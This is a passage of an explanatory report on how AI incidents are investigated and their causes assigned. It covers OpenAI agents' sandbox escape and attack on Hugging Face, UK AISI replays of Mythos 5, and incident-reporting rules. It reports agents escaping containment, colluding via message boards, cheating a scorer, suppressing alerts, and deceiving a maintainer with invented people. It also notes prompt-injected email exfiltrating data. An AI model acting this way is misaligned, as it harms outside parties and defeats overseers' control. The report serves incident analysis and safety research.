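| Hugging Face had security flaws, and some users had exposed their credentials | Hugging Face and those users | Only as events in the attack |

### How the terms of the inquiry narrowed the causes

OpenAI set the period that the independent inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the training runs in May, the late-May sighting and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until 19 July. OpenAI explained that a model first gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's records and the transcripts both support the end date. The period makes sense for an inquiry into the attack itself, but an inquiry into how the agents learned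 to behave this way would have had to go back at least to May.

The two sides also agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions and whether they collaborated. The seventh, which OpenAI asked METR to add, was whether ExploitGym had contributed. The agreement excluded the models' training, the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. None of the questions therefore covered the warning of 27 June, although it fell within the agreed dates.

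These limits prevented Wijk and colleagues from pursuing at least one promising line of inquiry. A researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents followed instructions from other agents. OpenAI later gave a similar explanation for the unauthorised communication, but METR had not seen the company's report before publication and had no mandate to check its claims.

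METR had reason to accept these terms, since it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that these considerations influenced their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also got a great deal in return, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while OpenAI's investigation was still under way. A wider inquiry without that material might have learned less about the agents.

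Under these terms, even a better AI analyst than GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to leave out most of the company's decisions. Wijk and colleagues list what they did not examine, but a reader who sees only their findings could easily conclude that the agents and the benchmark explain the attack.

### Five shorter explanations

The early press stories drew on the companies' July announcements and mostly described an escape. In public broadcaster KQED's version, the models had orders to hack but not to "leave the building". This suggests that the main problem was **a weak sandbox**. The agents did use previously unknown flaws in the package server to get out, which is strong but incomplete evidence for this explanation.

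Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* says the agents wanted "to steal the answers" to the test. That motive would suggest hiding the answers better as the fix. OpenAI later found that most of the agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Some continued the attack for days after finding the answer, so hiding the answers at Hugging Face would not have removed their main motive.

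**A flawed benchmark** is a more plausible cause, given how many of the discussed tasks were unsolved. OpenAI and METR both treat ExploitGym's impossible tasks as an important part of the explanation, though neither blames the benchmark alone.

Some critics found OpenAI's account too mundane and blamed **a misaligned model** that had learned to cheat in training. They rejected the idea of a rare coincidence, arguing that some tasks will always be broken and that companies deliberately train their models to persist, so a safe model has to cope with both. They cited OpenAI's own report, which documents the rise in cheating during training. The history of the message boards supports their view, since agents created one in May and another within three days of the server's return in July.

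Their explanation also may not fully account for why some agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes agents that saw the board, recognised the activity as unethical and declined to join. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran on one model. If the agents that refused also ran on it, the model's tendencies cannot fully explain the difference. The agents' tasks, their remaining budgets and the messages they read probably mattered too.

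**A failed incident response** was the explanation that most alarmed OpenAI's critics, because people had seen agents communicating and let them continue. State officials had complained about poor oversight before the technical report appeared. *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), which the Alabama Attorney General released two days before the report, announced a subpoena over the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The Iowa Attorney General, Brenna Bird, called the episode a badly managed security test. These officials were asking for evidence and did not yet have the details of the June warning.

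California blames **a negligent company** in its lawsuit of 16 November, the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state rejects the story of "rogue" AI and alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment with known kinds of weakness and without proper oversight. A nonprofit makes a similar claim in a separate suit, described in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

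The complaint lists three conditions but traces them all to one company's decisions. Pacer and Lombrozo's participants liked explanations that trace several causes to a single origin. The complaint could still be right, since OpenAI did control the models, the environment and the oversight.

The state still has to prove its allegations. According to one passage in the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The technical report instead says that OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that its responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials and contacted the company the next day.

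OpenAI says the suit unfairly singles it out. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a spokesperson replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. The state alleges that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the incidents were not rare at OpenAI, but the number alone does not show whether the company was more careless than its competitors.

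### What each repair would leave in place

Each of these explanations recommends a different repair:

| Single cause | Recommended repair | Conditions left in place | Could a similar incident still occur? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model | Retire the model and train its successors not to cheat | The shared server, missing monitoring and slow escalation | Yes. On 19 July, agents running on a different model broke into OpenAI's systems, using material that earlier agents had left behind. |
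| A weak sandbox | Close the known holes and restrict the network | Models that look for new holes and have days to find them | Yes. OpenAI closed the known holes in July, and agents soon found others. |
| A flawed benchmark | Remove the impossible tasks | The same training, server and monitoring | Yes. The first message board grew out of ordinary training tasks with missing files. |
| A failed incident response | Set clear rules for stopping a run | The agents' reasons for cheating and the flaws they exploit | Yes, if staff miss the activity or notice it too late. |
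| A negligent company | Impose penalties and court-ordered changes | Anything the order does not cover, and similar risks at other companies | Possibly. It depends on what the court requires. |

The examples in the last column are events that OpenAI reports. Of these, the rebuilt server comes closest to testing a single repair directly. OpenAI removed the shared credentials and blocked the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator access, but it did not change the models or their tasks. The agents then found another route. This does not prove that every sandbox would fail, because a design with no shared server would have removed the route as well as the flaw.

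Stopping the run for good on 27 June might well have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, even if every other problem had remained. But if OpenAI had fixed the known flaw and restarted the run, the result might have been the same as in July. Complete isolation from the internet would also have protected Hugging Face, but the attack on OpenAI's own systems took place largely inside the company's network.

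Fast detection matters because the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level control across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule addresses the June failure, in which responders understood the alert correctly but let the run continue. The rule would have made a difference only if OpenAI had classed that alert as severe.

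More monitoring alone would not be enough either. The lawsuit also says OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

OpenAI's plan covers four areas: security, monitoring, model training and incident response. The blog post adds training agents to stop safely when a task is broken. None of the four areas involves running fewer agents or giving them smaller budgets. OpenAI has a reason to keep budgets large because it wants to know what its models can do with plenty of time. Large budgets also give a model more time to find a way out, so the other protections have to be stronger during those tests.

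### Judging the missed warnings fairly

OpenAI's technical report says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its blog post, published the same day, says they "should have". Only the blog post's wording implies that the staff fell short of a standard.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge what the responders should have done. Like the students whom Fischhoff told the outcome, anyone who reads about the message board today knows that it led to the attack on Hugging Face. The responders in June did not know that, and agents told to attack software may often scan a network. OpenAI does not report how many similar alerts its staff had seen, or how many had turned out to be harmless.

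But the responders did not need to predict the attack. If stopping a run costs C, an intrusion would cost L, and stopping would prevent it, a pause is worthwhile when the probability p of an intrusion satisfies:

p > C / L

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause costs $100,000 and a serious intrusion costs $20 million. Pausing is then the right decision if the chance of an intrusion is above 0.5%, so responders should pause even if they think the chance is only 1%.

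The responders also knew, without hindsight, that the agents' isolation had failed. OpenAI intended these agents to work in isolation, but on 27 June its staff found them communicating and using the package server to reach other parts of the network. The case against the on-call staff is weaker if OpenAI never told them that they had to stop a run after such a failure, and the company now admits that its escalation rules needed to be clearer.

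A fairer test would use people who don't know the outcome. OpenAI could disguise the June alert, mix it with others from the same weeks and ask experienced responders elsewhere which runs they would stop. If most stopped this one, the criticism would not depend on hindsight. If most let it continue, the lesson would concern training and rules more than the judgement of a few people.

Hindsight can also make a fix look more effective than it is. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective reviews. If the current system includes those improvements, it had an advantage in this test that it would not have against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

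### Many causes and accountability

A long list of causes can make an incident look like bad luck. The phrase "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" can make the attack sound like a natural disaster, although people at OpenAI had chosen the training methods, the budgets and the safeguards. If every team contributed a little, each can blame the others, and a company can accept "lessons" without anyone having to answer for a decision.

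However, this does not follow from the causal argument. Suppose an attack required a shared server, missing monitoring and a decision to let the run continue. Changing any one of them would have prevented it. Each would score 1 on Du and Chen's measure, not one third, because responsibility for a joint cause is not a fixed quantity that people divide. Three managers who each controlled one condition could all be fully answerable for the attack.

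Blame depends on what people knew, what their duties were and what they could reasonably have done, as well as on what they caused. The law makes similar distinctions. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins notes that a hacking offence requires somebody to hack knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. California is instead suing OpenAI under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants the court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices.

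The lawsuit shows that an account with several causes can still hold one organisation responsible. Its broader claim, that an internal culture put growth ahead of safety, is harder to act on. Culture could explain almost any failure at a company, so a useful account has to connect it to particular decisions, such as running the evaluation without monitoring or restarting it on 7 July.

Holding companies accountable can also make evidence harder to obtain. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to disclose less, which is part of METR's argument for protecting voluntary cooperation. But because cooperation was voluntary, OpenAI could keep its training and its response to the warnings outside the independent inquiry, and those were the areas where its own decisions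 mattered most. Legal duties to report incidents could make investigators less dependent on a company's willingness to cooperate.

An incident report can preserve responsibility by naming the role that had the power to change each condition and stating what the person in that role knew. OpenAI's technical report does this in part for 27 June, when "on-call response staff" advised against stopping the run. But it says only that the evaluations "resumed on July 7", not who approved the restart or whether anyone told them what the responders had seen ten days earlier.

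## Rerunning an incident to test its causes: the UK AI Security Institute

METR's researchers could not rerun the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI had deactivated the main model. Agents also misbehaved that month in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI still had access to the model mainly responsible, so it could restart the agent partway through an attack, change the information the agent was working from, and see whether the agent carried on.

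### Nineteen unauthorised actions

The institute was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions in one of its 35 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs.

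In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, then invented several people to press the person who maintains the code to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

The institute's August report gives several contributing factors. The agent was persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. The agents had open internet access, the runs had no purpose-built monitor, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. Most of these factors concern the institute's own choices. Willison gave a shorter explanation, that open internet access and disabled filters made the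 attacks "entirely unsurprising".

The run counts are evidence that the set-up does not explain everything. Internet access was necessary, because an agent without it could not have reached the maintainer, but Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 34 of 35. The faulty prompt is not a full explanation either, because agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

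### Restarting the agent in mid-attack

When an agent's transcript grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces it with a summary and the agent continues from the summary. An investigator can edit that summary and restart the agent as if it had learned something different earlier.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the incident using a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. Each replay lasted up to 50 turns and had no internet access. Another model made up realistic responses to the agent's commands.

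A replay resembles the step-level tests other researchers have used on teams of agents, but here the researchers changed what the agent had been told instead of correcting one of its actions. They also ran every condition many times and compared the attack rates, because an agent may act differently each time.

The original summary called the maintainers "personas", so the researchers replaced this and similar words with neutral ones. They then wrote 16 clarifications, including that the attack would affect real people, that the maintainers were not authorised targets, and that compromising the project would not lead to the flag. For each model, the researchers ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, 25 with four, and so on up to 16, for a total of 225. They chose at random which clarifications to include.

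The clarifications did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it continued in three of 25.

The researchers also questioned Mythos 5 without letting it resume the task. With about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It could therefore draw the right conclusion when asked, but it still attacked.

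Twenty-five replays are enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. If the clarifications had lowered the true rate from 100% to 95%, the chance of still seeing 25 attacks in 25 replays would be:

0.95²⁵ ≈ 28%

Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that three attacks occurred under an explicit ban, since an agent should obey such a ban every time. The other 22 replays are more informative about causes. The summary already stated that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, with no visible effect, but a direct order stopped most of the attacks. This supports the institute's suspicion in August that the missing instruction had contributed.

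The replays show what would have stopped an attack already under way, which may differ from what would have prevented one. Mythos 5 had already approached the project under a false identity before the point where the replays begin. The edited summary still contained the agent's ranked list of next steps, which included the malicious change, so some of the 25 attacks may have happened because the agent was following its plan. It would be useful to run another replay with the malicious change removed from the list.

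### Justifications that grew with the attack

The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its conduct. This is evidence against the explanation that the model attacked because it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, since correcting that belief should then have stopped the attack. The model may still have returned to the false belief whenever it resumed work, because its answer to a question may not reflect what it assumes during a task.

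Another experiment suggests that the belief was partly a result of the attack. The researchers took the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications and questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer the attack went on, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. A second model, Opus 5, reviewed what the agent had found in the meantime. It judged that the findings counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, were neutral in six and supported a link in only one.

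Mythos 5's arguments were poor. The most common, made in 90% of responses, was that a file of instructions for Claude marked the project as bait for the exercise, but many real programmers keep such a file. In 34% of responses, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

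Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning the model favoured conclusions that would let it continue the task. They doubt that a lack of ability explains it, because less capable Claude models made such arguments less often. But in many replays, Mythos 5 attacked without considering harm at all. It had no need to excuse harm it hadn't considered, so at least some of the attacks need another explanation.

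### Newer models and awareness of being tested

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, several times each. Every challenge began with a summary of failed attempts. This table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it did not:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
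|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

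The two zeros mean different things. GPT-5.5 did not attack, mostly because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack if doing so were easier. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, because the model ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never tried to deliver malicious code here, but all three frequently continued the attack when the researchers restarted them partway through Mythos 5's run. The researchers counted preparations as attacks in the replays, which accounts for some of the difference. A model may also be more willing to continue an attack that it seems to have started. Only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, and it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested.

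That suspicion complicates the comparison. In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, although it identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Later Claude models were much more aware of the test. They may behave better because they notice it or because their training improved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explains the improvement. The institute says it cannot confidently credit training.

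A rough calculation shows how much awareness could hide. Suppose that Opus 5.5 recognised the test in 80% of its 300 runs (an invented figure) and always behaved well when it did. Only the other 60 runs would then be informative about its behaviour elsewhere. If it attacked in 5% of such runs, the chance of seeing no attacks would be:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

The true rate in those runs would therefore probably be below 5%, still far less than Mythos 5's 60%. On these assumptions, awareness alone would not explain the improvement. The argument fails if the model recognised nearly all the tests without writing this down.

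cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that Anthropic has looked for such awareness inside its models as well as in their words. In the company's own audits, it shaped a choice in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to treat awareness as another condition and vary it.

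Models that think their surroundings are fake cause the opposite problem, because they may attack more freely than they would in reality. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated. Its 32% figure is therefore hard to interpret, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays. If later models recognise simulations as easily, replays will become less informative.

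### Opus 5 as simulator, judge and test subject

In this investigation, Opus 5 simulated the internet, ran the 100 challenges and classified the models' output. People decided which facts to change, compiled the list of invalid arguments and drew the conclusions about causes. The researchers asked Opus 5 narrow questions, such as whether an agent had continued the attack, so it had no opportunity to attribute the incident to a single cause.

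Opus 5 was also one of the models under test, as were several other Claude models. GPT-5.6 Sol had been too lenient towards the agents it studied for METR. If Opus 5 was similarly lenient towards Claude models, it would have missed some of their attacks. That cannot explain Mythos 5's high rate, but it could help explain Opus 5's own rate of 1%, which is the figure that most needs human checking.

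Motivated reasoning can mislead an AI analyst even without such loyalty. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident in which one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. Anthropic's wider search for similar cases also relied on an AI analyst. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company filtered about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. This result is reassuring only if Claude judged the agents by their actions rather than their stated reasons.

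### Comparing the two explanations

Anthropic's first public response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was about how to test capable agents safely. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed this incident and several of the company's own to both a failure of operational security and two problems with its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

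The institute's explanation moved in the same direction. Its August list was mainly about the set-up, but its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) presents the model's behaviour as an additional dimension, alongside improvements to security. Anthropic published its investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. The two groups had shared and discussed their findings, so their investigations were not fully independent. METR is to conduct an independent review.

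Both organisations blame motivated reasoning, and the replays indirectly support this explanation. The institute adds that safety training may have carried over well to direct questions but badly to long, difficult tasks. Anthropic's phrase, a willingness to do harm, suggests that the model understands the harm and goes ahead. The replays fit both ideas, because in either case the model would give the right answer and then attack.

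Another replay could help separate these explanations. The researchers could ask Mythos 5 whether the attack would harm a real person, leave its correct answer in the transcript and let it continue. If it then stopped, it had probably been failing to apply what it knew. If it attacked anyway, Anthropic's description would fit better.

The institute also suspects that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task. It acknowledges that its evidence for this is indirect, because it lacks information about how Anthropic trained the model.

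### When two effects add up to more than the whole

It is tempting to turn results like these into shares of blame, but that fails when causes interact. Suppose that replays of an invented incident vary two conditions, whether the task looks impossible and whether the agent has a clear ban on outside targets. The attack rates are:

| | Task looks solvable | Task looks impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ban | 0% | 5% |
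| No ban | 5% | 60% |

The incident happened with an impossible-looking task and no ban. Making the task look solvable would cut the rate from 60% to 5%, a fall of 55 percentage points. Adding a ban would also cut it by 55 points. The two effects sum to 110 points, although there were only 60 to remove. They overlap because most of the attacks needed both conditions:

interaction = 60 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 50 points

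An investigator could assign 30 of the 60 points to each condition. The shares would add up, but neither would match the effect of a repair, which is 55 points if it comes first and 5 if it comes second. The team responsible for the second repair might conclude that its problem hardly mattered. If the first repair later failed, the second would again make a difference of 55 points.

An experiment's starting point matters for the same reason. An investigator who tested the impossible-looking task only with the ban in place would see the rate rise from 0% to 5% and might dismiss the task as a minor factor.

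The institute's own replays leave a similar gap. The researchers added the ban on top of all 16 clarifications, and the attack rate fell by 88 points. The ban might have worked equally well alone, or it might have worked only because the agent also had evidence that the maintainer was real. Running 25 replays with the ban and no clarifications would help settle this.

### Decisions that nobody can replay

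Replays can test only the conditions that somebody thinks to vary. These replays changed the agent's information and swapped one model for another, but they did not vary whether the original task looked impossible, which the institute had named as a likely factor.

Investigators also cannot rerun an organisation's decisions. UK AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. A replay without internet access would show that the attack fails, but not why nobody had reconsidered the risk. Anthropic says its earlier system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, had described both of the problems it blames. An investigator would have to interview the institute's staff and read their records to learn whether anyone there took those warnings into account when planning the tests.

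The institute cannot properly test its suspicion about training, for a different reason. Somebody would have to train two versions of the model, one with the suspect rewards and one without, and put both through the same replays. Only Anthropic could do that with Mythos 5, and it would be expensive.

The institute could start fixing its tests without settling these questions. It is restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. The first two should limit the damage whether an agent attacks because of a false belief, a bad plan or its training.

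## Incident reporting rules and automated classification of AI incidents

The UK AI Security Institute had its own records and could rerun the model, but regulators usually have to rely on a company's incident report. If the form has a single box for the cause, the company will probably name one cause, even if its engineers found several. Public databases that sort each incident into one category create the same problem.

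### The EU's root cause analysis

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose AI models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". Companies can comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). They can also comply in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

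According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a company that signs the Code must report the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the "chain of events", the model's involvement, any corrective actions and a "root cause analysis". The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

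Under the Code's third draft, a "root cause analysis" could include more than one cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes the draft's requirement to describe the AI outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation". A company could list as many factors as it found, but only factors behind the model's outputs. In the attack on Hugging Face, these would include the training and the impossible tasks, but not obviously the advice on 27 June to let the run continue, which would fit better under the chain of events.

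Ezell and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the EU had not explained how to conduct a root cause analysis or what evidence to use. In November 2025, the Commission published a reporting template to make reports more consistent (MLex, 2025). Two companies can fill in the same template and still stop their investigations at very different points.

The rules may also not cover some internal research models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Read literally, this could exclude the unreleased model that ran nearly all the agents in the attack on Hugging Face. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, so OpenAI might have had to report what those agents did, but that report would leave out most of the attack. The exclusion is harder to apply if a company later releases the model, because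 the research was then a stage in developing a product.

### California's four questions

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

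The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a frontier model. The reasons only have to show how the incident meets the legal definition, so a developer could complete the form correctly without explaining why it happened, though it could volunteer an explanation in the description.

SB 53 therefore covers internal models, but its definition of an incident is narrow. Three of the four kinds require actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Such deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. The attack on Hugging Face could probably qualify only under the fourth kind, and OpenAI could dispute whether it meets each part of that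 definition.

### Anthropic's revised explanation

Short reporting deadlines get information to regulators while they can still act on it, but early explanations are often wrong. The forum post *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* argues that financial and political pressure leads a laboratory to offer "a coherent story" before it has checked the evidence.

Anthropic had to correct a single-cause explanation of its own. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. A misconfiguration had given the models internet access, and Claude's written reasoning described the targets as part of a simulation. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. After rerunning parts of them and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards believing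 that the targets were simulated. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It also found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first AI-assisted search had missed.

A reporting form that accepted only one cause would have suited this case badly. AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, for example, divides harm caused by an AI system itself into "operational failure" and "misalignment". Anthropic would probably have chosen "operational failure" in July and "misalignment" later, but both are partly right. The company believes that isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and that its models misbehaved once they were online. If the form had allowed both answers, Anthropic could have added the second without withdrawing the first.

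An incident form also needs an option for an unknown cause. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and "could not identify a single root cause". It found examples of the reasoning in training transcripts, but they did not become more common during training. A company required to enter a root cause might have blamed those examples anyway.

### Eight language models and ten incidents

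The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws on news articles. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which eight models and two expert reviewers classified the same ten incidents. For each one, they rated the severity of ten types of harm, assigned a risk level under the EU's AI Act, chose one of seven risk domains and one of 24 subdomains, and answered three questions about causes.

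For ratings with a natural order, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O_ij / Σ(i − j)²E_ij

O_ij is the share of cases in which one rater chose level i and the other chose level j, and E_ij is the share expected by chance. As with Cohen's kappa, a score of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the gap, a disagreement of three levels counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

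Agreement between the two reviewers was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level. The models did worst on the EU risk level, where four of the eight scored below zero against the answers the reviewers agreed on after discussion. But all eight scored well above the human baseline on the causal questions.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the baseline was low. The team compared the reviewers with each other, but compared the models with the reviewers' agreed answers. Suppose that two reviewers agree on 60% of incidents and later settle the rest by adopting each reviewer's answer equally often:

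- reviewers' agreement with each other: 60%
- each reviewer's agreement with the final answers: 60% + 20% = 80%

A model that matched 70% of the final answers would beat the baseline of 60% and still do worse than either reviewer.

The causal questions were also simple. MIT's scheme covers whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. A classifier can answer all three without identifying any contributing factors. In the invented invoice run, the answers might be "AI", "unintentional" and "after release" whether or not the checking agent skipped its check.

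To improve the EU ratings, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human baseline on every scheme. But the team developed, selected and tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents. Suppose that a prompt is really right 60% of the time. It has a 17% chance of getting at least eight of ten incidents right by luck. If a team tries six such prompts and their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is:

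1 − (1 − 0.17)⁶ ≈ 67%

Results on the same ten incidents would not be independent, so the real chance would be lower but could still be substantial. MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some incidents for testing.

The pilot allowed only one category per scheme. The team suggests that future models could instead score how relevant each category is. A classifier could then mark an incident as both a security failure and a malicious attack, although the scores would not show whether both were necessary for the harm.

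### What a news article leaves out

The reviewers and the models used only the database's reports, and the reviewers were told to ignore anything else they knew. Their agreement therefore shows that they interpreted the reports the same way, but not that the reports were accurate. If every article about an incident blames a rogue model, careful classifiers may do the same even if that explanation is wrong.

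An article's emphasis can also affect how an incident is classified. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, counts an event as an incident if it led to harm and as a hazard if it plausibly could have. On 10 August 2026, its automated press monitor had two entries on overlapping attacks by AI agents. The explanation in OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) refers to "direct harm". The explanation in OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) refers to "potential dangers", because the article behind that entry was mostly about the need for regulation. Someone counting the entries might count the same attacks twice.

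Ezell and colleagues give an example of how one broad category can cover different causes. The same self-driving vehicle causes similar harm in two accidents, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. A database could label both as collisions caused by "distribution shift", meaning conditions unlike those in the training data. An engineer would need to know about the braking and the misread sign to prevent either accident from recurring.

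### A form for several factors

Ezell and colleagues propose that investigators look for three groups of factors when an AI agent causes harm:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the standing instructions, and the software that connects the model to its tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the situation. They include an unclear task, a faulty or overly powerful tool, and false or malicious information.
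- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

To test these possibilities, investigators need logs of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions. They also need documentation of the system, its recent changes, its tools and its permissions. For serious incidents, they may need to run the same version of the model. Companies would put the less sensitive information in the report and keep the rest for investigators who request it.

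EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows why the logs matter. Researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant disclose private data. Outsiders could tell that Microsoft's filters had failed, but they couldn't tell whether the model had misidentified the instructions as a user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those two errors might need different fixes.

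Companies may delete such logs before anyone needs them. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, so a company with that policy could delete the evidence of an incident before discovering it on day 40. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission expects companies to document relevant information before an incident happens. The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to describe their own part in it.

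The framework borrows from aviation's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them likely, unsafe supervision, and organisational influence. Ezell and colleagues accept that organisational practices can start a chain of causes, but none of their three groups specifically covers supervision or management. They say their list is incomplete, and investigators could easily add HFACS's two upper levels.

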